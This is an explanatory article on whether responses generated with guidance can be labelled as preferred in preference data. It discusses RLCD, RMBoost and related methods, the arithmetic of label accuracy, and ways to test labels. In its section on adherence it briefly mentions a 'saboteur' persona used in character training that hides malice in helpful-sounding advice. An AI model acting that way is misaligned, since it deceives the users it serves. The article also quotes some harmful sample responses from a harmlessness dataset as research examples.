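# Whether Conditioning Language Models on Guidance Produces Reliably Preferred Responses for Preference Data

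## What is guided generation, and why are its responses labelled as preferred?

A chat assistant is a language model, a program that continues text, which developers have trained further to produce responses people want. Much of this further training uses preference data, which consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt (a question, or a conversation so far) and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Originally, human annotators read both responses and picked the better one. That is slow and expensive, so developers have looked for ways to label the responses without annotators.

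Guided generation is one way to produce preference data. The developer adds guidance to the model's input, which is text meant to improve or steer the response, such as a principle, a rubric, a summary of what a user likes, or feedback on a draft. A response written with this text in the input is guided, and a response to the same prompt without it is unguided. The developer then labels the guided response as chosen and the unguided one as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. This is called a label by construction because it depends only on how the responses were produced. Such labels cost almost nothing, but they are used in training exactly as human judgements are, so it matters a good deal whether they are correct.

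### What a model learns from a pair

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. The older one goes through a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)* that stands in for human preference. To train it, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

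Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected response a score of 1. The difference is 1, the probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap. If the label is wrong, so that the response scored 2 is marked as rejected, the difference becomes −1, the probability about 0.27, and the loss about 1.31. Training now pushes the two scores together and then past each other. The strength of the push is one minus the probability, which is 0.73 for the wrong label and 0.27 for the right one, so a wrong label has the most effect on pairs the reward model had ordered correctly.

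Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the policy, the language model that produces the responses. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. DPO computes a response's score from the policy itself, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. This is the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy π and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, multiplied by a constant β. Replacing *r* with this score in the loss above gives the DPO loss. Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected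 ones. A wrong label affects the policy directly, because there is no reward model that a developer could test first.

### Two ways to label without annotators

One substitute for annotators is a judge, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model answers the same prompt twice, and the two responses differ only because the model samples its words at random. The judge then receives the conversation, an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and the two responses as options A and B. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label.

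Two samples from the same model on the same prompt tend to be about equally good, so the judge has to choose between near-ties, which a weak judge does badly.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), proposed changing how the pair is generated instead. The developer guides the model toward a better answer for one response and a worse answer for the other, so the two usually differ clearly and the developer already knows which was meant to be better. The researchers acknowledged that a classifier normally learns most from examples near the boundary between its classes, and that their method gives up some of those examples for labels that are more often right. They thought this was worthwhile because nobody could label the close cases reliably anyway. Their method also avoids the need for a judge, which must have both responses in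 its input at once and therefore takes a lot of computation for long texts.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a further reason for labelling by construction in *RMBoost*. They argued that judges make mistakes mostly when they must weigh several qualities at once, such as relevance and completeness, whereas language models are good at changing a text in a specified direction. This is an empirical assumption, and it may not hold for some models and some kinds of guidance.

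### The RLCD recipe

RLCD starts with a set of prompts and a language model that has had no preference training. In the harmlessness experiment, the prompts were about 40,000 conversations, many of them with offensive content or a user who wants something unethical. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B (7 billion and 30 billion parameters) generated the responses.

In one of these conversations, a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation, the assistant gives advice on forged documents and rumours, and the user then wants to claim that someone is a paedophile. The developer turns this conversation *p* into a positive prompt *p₊* and a negative prompt *p₋* by adding a short description in parentheses just before the assistant's next turn, for instance "harmless, helpful response" in the positive prompt and "harmful, unhelpful response" in the negative one. Yang and colleagues wrote sixteen such pairs for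 this task and drew one at random each time. To sharpen the contrast, they also put the opposite description on the assistant's earlier turns, so that the positive prompt reads as a conversation in which a harmful assistant suddenly turns harmless.

The model then answers each prompt once. Given the positive prompt, LLaMA-7B replied that the plan was a bad idea, that the claim was probably false and that it could have serious consequences for the person's life. Given the negative prompt, it replied "By all means, please do". The first response is labelled as chosen and the second as rejected, and no model or person checks the labels.

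Without descriptions in its prompt, the same model suggested a tweet making the accusation in one sample and a vaguer slur in the other. Both help the user do harm, but the judge gave the second a 0.577 probability of being better, which is further from 0.5 than for most of the pairs it labelled.

The loss compares two responses to the same prompt *x*, but *p₊* and *p₋* are different prompts. The added words in parentheses therefore have to go, and both responses are paired with the plain conversation *p*, which is how Yang and colleagues print their examples. This also fits the later use of the reward model, which will score responses to ordinary conversations without the added words. But removing them changes what the label means. The chosen response was the one that a request for harmlessness produced, and now it is supposed to be the better response to *p* in the eyes of someone who never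 saw that request.

Yang and colleagues gave two rules for writing the descriptions. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, and the two should be worded as similarly as possible so that the responses do not also differ in tone, length or topic. A reward model could otherwise learn these accidental differences along with the intended one, or instead of it. They found that a developer's effort is often better spent on matching the wording than on strengthening the contrast. The rest of the method is the standard pipeline of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. In their human evaluations, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies that had learned from a judge's labels.

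### Other ways to build the pair

RLCD sets a guided response against an oppositely guided one. Other designs change what stands on either side.

The idea of judging a response's quality by how it was generated slightly predates RLCD. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked responses by the strength of the set-up that produced them, a method called ALMoST. Their rule of thumb was that responses are better when the model is larger and the prompt contains more and better example conversations. They gave each query to five set-ups, ranging from LLaMA-30B with three carefully written examples to LLaMA-7B with a single ordinary one, and any two of the five responses could form a pair. The examples are the guidance, and they vary in amount and quality rather than in direction.

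Later in 2023, Huang, Zhao and colleagues combined three designs in a system called AutoPM, described in *Learning Preference Model for LLMs via Automatic Preference Data Generation*. In one, GPT-3.5 writes both responses together, following a request such as "generate a useful answer A, and a useless answer B". Asked to put a sentence about a cake and a grandmother into the active voice, it gave the active sentence as A and the original passive one as B. Another design starts from a good response and has the model worsen it step by step, by deleting useful content, replacing it or inserting something irrelevant. The version from the earlier step is the chosen one. The third design marks GPT-3.5's response as chosen over one from a much smaller model, with no guidance given to either model.

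In revision, a model writes a guided response by changing a draft. RMBoost uses this method to make drafts worse as well as better. The model writes a first response, and the developer decides whether the second will be labelled "more preferred" or "less preferred" before it is written. The model then rewrites the first response to fit that label, with a list of qualities to attend to. If the label is "less preferred" and the task is summarization, the model might be told to damage the coverage and accuracy of its own summary, and the original draft becomes the chosen response.

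SynPO, introduced in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), uses improvement alone. The developers train a copy of the model as an "improver" on the current model's responses and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same 18,000 prompts. The improver then revises the current model's responses to new prompts, and each revision becomes the chosen response. In the first round, the rejected response is the unrevised draft. In later rounds, the draft comes from the newly trained model but the rejected response still comes from the initial model, so the difference between the chosen and rejected responses reflects earlier rounds of training as well as the revision. SynPO also keeps only pairs with a large gap in scores from a scoring model, so it relies partly on a kind of judge.

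In the last design, a teacher model responds with guidance and a student model responds without it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), and its responses are the chosen ones. The student, a smaller model such as Llama 3.1 8B, answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its responses are the rejected ones. DPO then trains the student on these pairs without the system prompt. Because the chosen and rejected responses also come from different models, the student can lower its loss by learning any difference between the two models, even one unrelated to the persona.

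A developer can avoid that complication by using one model for both roles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the teacher and student share the same base weights, but only the teacher sees the constitution, and the student learns from the teacher's scores of the student's responses. This is distillation, and it has no rejected responses, so there is no preference label to get wrong. The developer still relies on the constitution making the teacher's responses better.

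### What the label takes for granted

Someone who marks a guided response as chosen may mean that the model followed the guidance, that guided responses are better on average, or that the guided response is better in this particular pair. The labels are all correct only if the third claim holds for every pair. The first two are easier to show, so people may be tempted to rely on them instead.

Adherence is the degree to which a response does what the guidance asks. An adherent response can still fail to be better or worse as intended. When an expert reviewed a sample of AutoPM's pairs, the chosen response was better in 83% of those from opposite descriptions, and most of the remainder were about equal. Huang and colleagues traced some of these ties to requests where the "bad" quality does no harm. For example, a model told to give a fabricated and exaggerated answer to a request for a story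 may comply perfectly and write a decent story. Adherence and quality differ even more for the personas of Maiya and colleagues, which include a sarcastic one, an over-apologetic one, and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. For the saboteur, "chosen" can only mean more in character. Such pairs are fine if the intended evaluators want responses that are in character, but pooling them with data on helpfulness would do serious harm.

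Kim and colleagues tested their ranking of five set-ups by having GPT-4 compare each one with an outside model, Alpaca-7B, on 80 questions in both orders. The strongest set-up won 77 of its 160 comparisons, the next 39, the next 17, and the two weakest 12 each. The ranking therefore mostly held on average, although the rule of thumb had predicted a difference between the bottom two. Yet they wrote that their assumptions were "often wrong" for individual responses, because sampling is random, and they filtered the pairs before training on them. A strong set-up can still give a worse response than a weak one to a particular question.

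Label accuracy is the share of pairs in which the intended evaluators prefer the chosen response, and it cannot be inferred from average scores. If guidance improves the response by 6 points in four pairs out of ten and worsens it by 1 point in the other six, the average gain is 1.8 points, but 60% of the labels are wrong. If guidance instead improves the response by 1 point in eight pairs and worsens it by 6 points in the other two, the average falls by 0.4 points, but 80% of the labels are right.

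The labels on individual RLCD pairs can be doubtful. In one of Yang and colleagues' randomly selected examples, a user has been making insulting remarks about fat people. LLaMA-30B's response to the positive prompt expressed understanding of why the user was asking and wondered whether the user had ever met a fat person. Its response to the negative prompt expressed regret about the stigma and spoke warmly of the fat people it claimed to know. The first response is labelled as preferred, though many readers would choose the second. Yang and colleagues also compared their labels with the preferences of a separate reward model trained on human preference data, which is only a proxy for human judgement. Chance agreement would be 50%. The reward model's preferences matched 54% of the harmlessness labels when LLaMA-7B generated the responses and 60% when LLaMA-30B did. For helpfulness, the figures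 were 68% and 74%.

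## When should guidance produce the better response?

Yang and colleagues used the same method and varied only the task and the size of the generating model. Their labels agreed with a reward model trained on human preferences on anywhere from slightly more than half of pairs to about three-quarters. A developer can partly predict how high the agreement will be.

### Three conditions

A guided response should be better than an unguided one if the guidance concerns something the evaluators value, the model follows it, and nothing else the evaluators value gets worse. Each condition can fail even when the other two hold.

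Even a well-meaning user can give mistaken guidance. Suppose a user complains that an assistant gave the wrong year for a battle, but the year was right. A model that revises its answer to fit the complaint follows the guidance fully but makes the answer false.

If the model ignores the guidance, the guided and unguided responses are two samples from the same distribution, and the preference label is no more accurate than chance.

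The requirement that nothing else gets worse is the hardest to meet, because guidance usually covers only one or a few of the many qualities evaluators care about. In the harmlessness experiment, Yang and colleagues wanted responses that were relevant and helpful as well as inoffensive, rather than pleasantries like "Sorry." But a model asked for a harmless response can comply by just apologizing. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar problem, and one of their instructions told the judge to choose the less harmful response but avoid any that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

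Telling the model that it is an expert in some field, as developers often do at the start of a prompt, has the same difficulty. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that such prompts made responses show deeper expertise but also made them longer, less clear and less direct. The extra depth seemed to come largely from style, such as more cautious wording and more structured recommendations, rather than from better facts. That style is often welcome in medicine and psychology, where people want to hear about risks and uncertainty. Someone who wants a quick answer to a simple question may well prefer the response without the expert role.

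A guided response can be slightly worse on some qualities and still be better overall if its gains on others outweigh the losses. The preference label then depends on how much weight evaluators give each quality, which varies between people and prompts. A developer who labels every expert-role response as chosen is using one set of weights for all people and prompts.

*Principled Personas* (2025) notes that researchers have often used expert roles on the implicit belief that they make a model more competent. It proposes measuring performance on a task with and without the role, which should not lower performance. This is a sensible minimum for someone who only wants good answers, but it is too weak for labelling, because guidance that makes no difference passes the test and yields labels that are right half the time.

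### Guidance that informs and guidance that exhorts

Some guidance gives the model information it did not have, such as a reference answer, a relevant document or a user's complaint. Other guidance only encourages the model to respond well. For example, RLCD's description "helpful response" contains no information about the question or what would help.

Exhortation can work only if the model can write better responses than it usually does. That was a reasonable assumption for LLaMA, which had no preference training and had learned to continue good and bad text alike, so a couple of words in parentheses could make a good continuation more likely. A finished chat assistant has less room to improve, because its developers have already trained it to be helpful without being told. *Principled Personas* presents the ideal model as one that is competent by default, without being asked to act like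 an expert. The better the model, the less a positive exhortation should add, although asking for a bad response can still create a difference in quality.

Information can improve a response even when the model is already doing as well as it can without it. Shen and colleagues' question-answering prompts included Wikipedia passages and a human-written reference answer. The instructions defined background information as crucial if it was in the reference answer. Both responses in a pair came from prompts with this material, so access to the reference answer did not distinguish them. But the reference answer gave the model a standard to work from, and indicated fairly clearly what to leave out when the instruction was to write a worse response.

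Guidance that spells out what "good" means falls between these extremes. RMBoost's instructions define qualities such as relevance, factuality and completeness in some detail. Shen and colleagues tried replacing the definitions with general words like "good response" and "bad response", then trained reward models on a mixture of human-labelled and generated pairs. Accuracy on held-out human preferences fell from 68.0% to 63.7% for question answering, from 90.2% to 88.3% for general prompts and from 77.3% to 75.8% for summarization. For question answering, the reward model also scored 63.7% when trained on the human-labelled pairs alone, so adding pairs generated with only general words did not improve accuracy. Wrong labels may not explain all of the drop, since the detailed instructions also make the responses more varied.

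Guidance based on a user's own circumstances can improve the response for that user but produce a label that doesn't hold for others. For example, a user might ask for a cake recipe, receive one with walnuts, and complain of an allergy. The model then writes a recipe without nuts, which is better for this user. But if the developer removes the complaint and pairs both recipes with the original request, the label implies that people who ask for cake prefer it without walnuts. Reference answers don't usually have this problem, because a correct fact is correct for everyone who asks.

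### From an average gain to a label

Suppose guidance satisfies the three conditions on average, so that guided responses are better than unguided ones by *d*. How often will the guided response in a pair be better?

It depends on how much quality varies between responses. Let *s* be the standard deviation of quality among responses to the same prompt, and assume that both kinds of response vary independently, by this amount, along a normal curve. The difference between two such responses then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, since both contribute variation. The guided response is better whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

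$$\text{label accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. If the average gain is half a standard deviation, 64% of the labels are right. A gain of one standard deviation makes 76% of them right, and it takes a gain of two to reach 92%.

Statisticians use the same formula for clinical trials, and it appears in *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) as the "win probability" of a treatment against a placebo. In its general form, each group has its own standard deviation, and increasing either one lowers the win probability. Guidance that makes responses less consistent therefore lowers label accuracy even if the average gain stays the same. With a gain of *s*, doubling the standard deviation of the guided responses reduces accuracy from 76% to 67%.

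These percentages are lower than most people would guess. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations "large". *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) illustrates it with the difference in average height between 13-year-old and 18-year-old girls, which anyone can see. Yet the formula gives only a 71% chance that a random 18-year-old is taller than a random 13-year-old. If someone always labelled the 18-year-old as the taller of the two, 29% of the labels would be wrong. About 79% of the 18-year-olds are taller than the *average* 13-year-old, but a preference pair contains one particular unguided response, which is sometimes unusually good.

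Accuracy falls further when the model ignores the guidance. Suppose guidance adds two standard deviations, the favourable case, but the model ignores it in 30% of pairs. The labels for those pairs are right only half the time, so overall accuracy is 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 79%. If the model still ignored the guidance that often, making it stronger could raise accuracy to at most 85%, even if every response that followed it were certain to be better.

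Revision has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the two responses vary independently, but a revision shares much of its text with the draft, so a good draft tends to lead to a good revision. If two scores each have standard deviation *s* and their correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of their difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which shrinks as *r* grows (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). When *r* is 0.5, this equals *s*, and label accuracy becomes Φ(*d*/*s*).

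| Average gain | Independent responses | Independent, guidance ignored in 30% of pairs | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*s* | 64% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.8*s* | 71% | 65% | 79% |
| 1*s* | 76% | 68% | 84% |
| 2*s* | 92% | 79% | 98% |

Revision does not always give better labels. Light edits keep the correlation high but also tend to keep the gain small. With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 0.5*s* makes 87% of labels right, while a gain of 0.1*s* makes only 59% right. If the edits do harm on average, a high correlation makes even more of the labels wrong. With the same correlation, an average loss of 0.5*s* leaves 13% of them right.

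The formula also assumes that the gain is the same for every prompt. If the gain instead varies between prompts, with a mean of *s* and again a standard deviation of *s*, accuracy falls only from 76% to 72%. But guidance now makes the response worse on average for about 16% of prompts, and most of the labels on those prompts are wrong. Collecting more pairs for these prompts will not correct the error, because the same guidance keeps producing it. If the prompts share a feature, such as being simple questions, a reward model can learn the wrong preference for all questions of that kind.

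Quality also may not follow a normal curve. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) simulated pairs of samples with different averages, spreads and skew. They found that estimates of the win probability calculated from the standardized difference in averages could be substantially biased, particularly with skewed data or unequal spreads. Guided responses could easily be skewed. Suppose that guidance improves nine responses in ten by *s* but makes the tenth a needless refusal, which is worse by 6*s*. The average gain is only 0.3*s*, and the formula gives an accuracy of 55% even after allowing for the extra variation, when the real figure is 68%. The percentages in the table are best used to see how slowly accuracy rises with the average gain, not to predict the accuracy of a particular dataset.

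### RLCD's case for pushing responses apart

On this arithmetic, opposite guidance makes labels more accurate because it widens the quality gap between the two responses. If a positive prompt raises quality by half a standard deviation and a negative prompt lowers it by the same amount, the gap is a full standard deviation, and label accuracy is 76% instead of the 64% that the positive prompt would give alone. Even if the positive response is not very good, the label is correct as long as that response is better than the negative one.

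Yang and colleagues' two rules for writing prompts are consistent with this account. A stronger contrast between the prompts increases *d*, and matched wording helps meet the condition that nothing else gets worse. Matched wording helps only partly, because other qualities may change along with the wanted one. The words "harmless" and "harmful" are very similar, but a harmless response may still be shorter and more evasive than a harmful one.

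The researchers also use a simplified mathematical model to explain why their labels should be better than a judge's. Each response has a true value on a single scale, such as harmlessness. These values are normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the prompt and a standard deviation of 1. A judge sees each value with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the response that appears higher. When both responses come from the same prompt, the judge is right 75% of the time, but only 52.8% of the time if their true values differ by at most 0.2.

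In this model, RLCD uses no judge and labels responses only by which prompt produced them. If the two prompts produce responses of the same average quality, 50% of labels are right. As the gap in average quality grows, accuracy approaches 100%, but the responses become so easy to tell apart that a reward model learns little from them.

Pushing the responses apart can also improve accuracy on close pairs. In a simulation with a gap of 3 between the averages, Yang and colleagues found that 57.4% of RLCD's labels on close pairs were correct, a higher share than the judge's. This is because even when two responses end up nearly equal, the one from the positive prompt is still somewhat more likely to be better.

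With a gap of 3, only about 1.2% of pairs are close by this definition, compared with about 11% when both responses come from the same prompt. But a gap that large implies that 98% of all labels are right, whereas the measured agreement of 54% to 74% corresponds to gaps of about 0.14 to 0.9. In the simplified model, RLCD's accuracy on close pairs at a gap of 0.9 is 52.3%, slightly below the judge's 52.8%.

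That comparison is a little unfair to RLCD, because the real judges also did worse than the model assumes. Their helpfulness labels agreed with the reward model in 56% of pairs with LLaMA-7B and 66% with LLaMA-30B, against 68% and 74% for RLCD. Yang and colleagues took the judges' shortfall from 75% as a sign that real judges make larger errors than assumed. If the judge's error is large enough to produce the 66% figure, its accuracy on close pairs drops to about 51.6%, and RLCD is ahead again by less than a percentage point. The model therefore supports RLCD when judges are weak, but RLCD's advantage on hard examples is tiny at realistic gaps.

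For harmlessness, the judges' labels agreed with the reward model in only 44% and 46% of pairs. The simplified model cannot produce these figures, because random error alone can lower accuracy to 50% but not below it. Either the judges or the reward model must have been wrong in a consistent direction. Guided responses can also be wrong in a consistent direction if the guidance concerns the wrong quality or damages another one. The simplified model rules this out by assuming that responses vary along a single scale, that evaluators care about that scale, and that the positive prompt moves responses up it. It shows how random variation affects the labels once the guidance is known to work.

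To test whether the contrast between prompts explained RLCD's success, Yang and colleagues used the positive prompt to generate both responses and had a judge label them. GPT-4 still preferred the policy trained with RLCD in 71% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the task, about as often as when the judge method used the plain prompt. They concluded that the contrast matters, rather than the wording of the positive prompt. They seem to be right about the wording. But the alternative differed from RLCD in how it obtained labels as well as in lacking a contrast, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

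Their analysis also implies that if a larger model's responses vary less, the same gap between averages is larger relative to *s*, so close pairs become rarer. Yang and colleagues suggested using weaker wording in that case to keep some hard examples, though they had used the same prompts for both sizes of LLaMA.

### RMBoost's re-weighting argument

Shen and colleagues compared the preference pairs that RMBoost generates with the pairs a developer would ideally have, and asked how far training on the generated pairs differs from training on the ideal ones.

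In the ideal dataset, a model writes two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt *x* independently, and people then choose a label *l*. The probability of a particular example is

$$P^*(x, y_1, y_2, l) = P(x)\,P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x)\,P^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The last term is the probability that people would choose this label after reading these two responses. With RMBoost, the developer picks the label first and the model then writes $y_2$ to fit it, following an instruction *I*:

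$$P^{\text{RMB}}(x, y_1, y_2, l) = P(x)\,P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(l)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)$$

Training on RMBoost's pairs is equivalent to training on the ideal pairs with the loss of each example multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities, which Shen and colleagues call the re-weighting factor β. (It has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) Two terms cancel, which leaves

$$\beta = \frac{P(l)}{P^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)} \times \frac{P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

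An example with a β of 5 counts five times as much as it should. If β were 1 for every example, training on the generated pairs would be as good as training on the ideal ones.

The derivation is sound up to this point, but Shen and colleagues then remove the first fraction. They argue that a developer can swap the two responses in each example and reverse the label to match. Labels favouring the first response then become exactly as common as those favouring the second. In their view, this makes both $P(l)$ and $P^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ uniform, so they cancel. Only the second fraction remains, and it is close to 1 when the instruction changes the distribution of responses only slightly.

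Flipping makes $P(l)$ equal to one half because $P(l)$ is the frequency of a label across the whole dataset. It does not change $P^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$, which concerns one particular pair. If nine people in ten prefer one summary to another, nine in ten still prefer it when the two appear in the opposite order. Flipping also does not affect training here, because Shen and colleagues' reward models score each response separately, so the flipped copy of an example has exactly the same loss as the original.

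The fraction that Shen and colleagues remove would reveal a wrong label. It is 0.5 divided by the probability that a person would agree with the label. Suppose the model has revised a draft and nine people in ten would prefer the revision. If the label also favours the revision, the fraction is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the developer had asked for a worse response and the label favours the draft, the fraction is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the wrong label gets nine times the weight of the right one. Shen and colleagues warn that this factor becomes enormous when a judge's label is wrong, because hardly anyone would have chosen that label. The same probability is in the denominator of their own formula, but they drop it because they treat the label picked in advance as the true one, which the derivation would have to show.

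If the model ignores both the draft and the instruction and writes a fresh response, each label is equally likely to favour the draft or the revision. The shortened formula wrongly implies that the training is free of bias, because the second fraction is exactly 1 for every pair. The full formula gives the correct result. In the example above, 90% of ideal labels would favour the revision and 10% the draft, and multiplying these shares by 0.56 and 5 respectively gives 50% each.

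The factor left after the cancellation measures how unusual the generated responses are. This matters because a reward model should learn from text like what it will later score. Shen and colleagues estimated the factor with a small model, Gemini-Nano-1, and found that the median was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. Part of this difference may come from the designs, since RLCD's factor covers two responses written under special prompts and RMBoost's covers only one.

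Labels can be doubtful even when the median on this measure is close to 1. In an optional step, Shen and colleagues had a judge compare the two responses in each pair and dropped the pairs where it disagreed with the label. This removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and fewer than 5% of RLCD's. They thought this was probably because RLCD changes only one quality at a time. The 25% is not an error rate, because the judge also makes mistakes and a revision may be harder to tell apart from its draft. But on this check RLCD's labels look considerably more reliable than RMBoost's, the reverse of the ranking by β.

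## How can the assumption be tested?

When a judge disagrees with a label assigned by construction, either the judge or the label may be wrong. To measure label accuracy, a developer has to show the pairs to the intended evaluators, or to a judge with a known error rate, and count how often they prefer the guided response.

### Setting up the comparison

The same model should write both responses to each prompt with the same sampling settings, so that only the guidance differs. The prompts should resemble those in the planned dataset. Evaluators then read the two responses in random order, without knowing which is guided. The wording can still reveal which response is guided, for example if one opens with "Here is a version without walnuts, as you asked", so it helps to check whether evaluators can guess.

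Randomizing the order of responses matters a great deal when the evaluator is a language model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older model families compare each pair in both orders. The judges picked the first response 78% of the time, and in 55% of pairs they picked a different winner when the order changed. Random error alone can't explain that many reversals. If a judge picks a given response with probability *p* regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. If the guided response always came first, judges like these would appear to confirm about 78% of the labels even if the guidance had no effect. A developer can run every pair in both orders and count reversals as ties, but this also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

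Evaluators should be allowed to report a tie. Suppose they prefer the guided response in 45% of pairs and the unguided one in 15%, and have no preference in the other 40%. If they must choose, the ties will split about evenly, and they will pick the guided response in about 65% of pairs. They could also pick it in 65% of pairs in a dataset with no ties, but then 35% of the labels would be wrong rather than 15%.

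The developer should also split the results by type of prompt. An overall figure of 65% could come from 90% on medical questions and 40% on simple factual ones. Ideally, the developer would choose the types before looking at the results, because with twenty types and no real differences, one will typically look significant by chance.

### What the controls isolate

If evaluators prefer the guided response in 65% of pairs, the cause could be the extra text in the prompt, a general push to try harder, or longer responses, rather than the content of the guidance.

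The simplest control compares two unguided samples. The win rate should be 50%, and a deviation too large to be chance points to a fault in the procedure, such as an uncorrected order effect. The control also shows how often evaluators call a tie when neither response was guided.

Another control replaces the guidance with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a paragraph about bird migration. If the responses still improve, the improvement doesn't come from the guidance's meaning. A stricter control uses a rubric written for a different prompt. This rubric has the right tone and format and may still encourage careful work, but it lacks the information needed for the current prompt. If it works as well as the proper rubric, then writing a separate rubric for each prompt adds nothing.

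In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) used this control on an assistant that listens to a conversation and offers its user hints of one to three words. The guidance was a memory profile describing the user's life and past events. With the user's own profile, 29.5% of hints exactly matched the reference hint. The rate was 4.7% without a profile and 4.4% with another user's profile. These two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the gain came from what the profile contained.

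RLCD's labels could be right because the positive prompt improves one response, or only because the negative prompt makes the other worse. A developer can find out which by comparing each response with an unguided one. If only the negative prompt has an effect, the positive prompt would be useless for labelling guided responses as better than unguided ones. If both prompts change the responses in the same way, the model is not responding to whether the prompt asks for better or worse behavior.

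Length matching tests whether evaluators simply prefer longer responses, but it is easy to get wrong. The developers of RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, required chosen responses to be no longer than rejected ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that this reversed the problem, making the shorter response the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs. It is safer to compare responses of nearly equal length, with small differences in both directions. The result without length matching is still worth reporting, because guidance may make a response longer by making it more complete.

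A judge may also respond to surface features other than length. In five public datasets, Chen and colleagues could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels from surface form alone. They warn that labels are particularly at risk of being predictable in this way when they come from how a response was generated, because the same process also shapes how the response looks. This applies to labels by construction. If guidance produces more bulleted lists and a judge favors bulleted lists, the judge will confirm the labels whether or not the content improved. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier to pick out the guided response from its length and formatting. If the classifier does nearly as well as the judge, the judge's agreement with the labels is weak evidence that guidance improved the content.

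### Who should judge

Evaluators who see the guidance tend to measure how well a response follows it. If the guidance says "avoid nuts", they will choose the cake recipe without walnuts. Evaluators who see only the request for a cake recipe can't know that the user is allergic to nuts, so they measure general preference. The person who made the request is the best judge of what they wanted, but if the developer will store the pair with the plain prompt, evaluators who see only that prompt are the right ones to test the label. A developer can also report both results, much as WildFeedback, which built a dataset from users' feedback in real conversations, compared responses with and without a checklist of the user's wishes.

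People also disagree with each other. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs of responses for Awuni and colleagues without knowing which models had written them. They could call a tie, and they gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs. When two people disagree on about a third of pairs, several people should read each pair.

A judge can rate responses poorly when it cannot see what the guidance was about, as Talukder and Haque's test of hints shows. They had two judge models rate hints on nine qualities, such as value and pertinence. The judges saw the recent conversation and the hint, but not the user's memory profile or the reference hint. Both scored hints written without the profile higher than hints written with it, by 3.29 to 3.09 out of 5 for one judge and 3.70 to 3.16 for the other.

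Human raters reached the opposite conclusion, giving an average of 4.01 to hints written with the profile and 3.18 to those written without it. The automatic comparisons with the reference hints also favoured the profile. The judges probably differed because a name from the user's past looks irrelevant to a judge with no information about that past, while a bland hint based on the last few sentences looks relevant. A developer who had labelled the profile-based hints as chosen and checked the labels with these judges would have concluded that most of them were wrong.

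The human evidence also has weaknesses. One person supplied 829 of the 1,144 ratings, and the researchers stopped early after looking at some of the results. The ratings also depended partly on whether the user went on to use the hint. Because the conversations already existed, hints that happened to fit what the user did next had an advantage. Still, Talukder and Haque had good reason to drop the judges' rubric from their conclusions, since its scores also agreed poorly with those from a rubric used in earlier research on the same task.

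A judge from the generator's own model family may share its errors. If both models learned the same wrong date for a battle, the judge will accept the mistake. The judge may also favour familiar text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported responses from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more than other judges supported the same responses. Judges also predicted their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

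Much of this bias should cancel out when one model writes both responses. Some may remain, because guidance makes a response less typical of what the model writes to the plain prompt, and a judge that favours predictable text could then underrate the guided response. The bias matters more in designs like Open Character Training, where the chosen and rejected responses come from different models.

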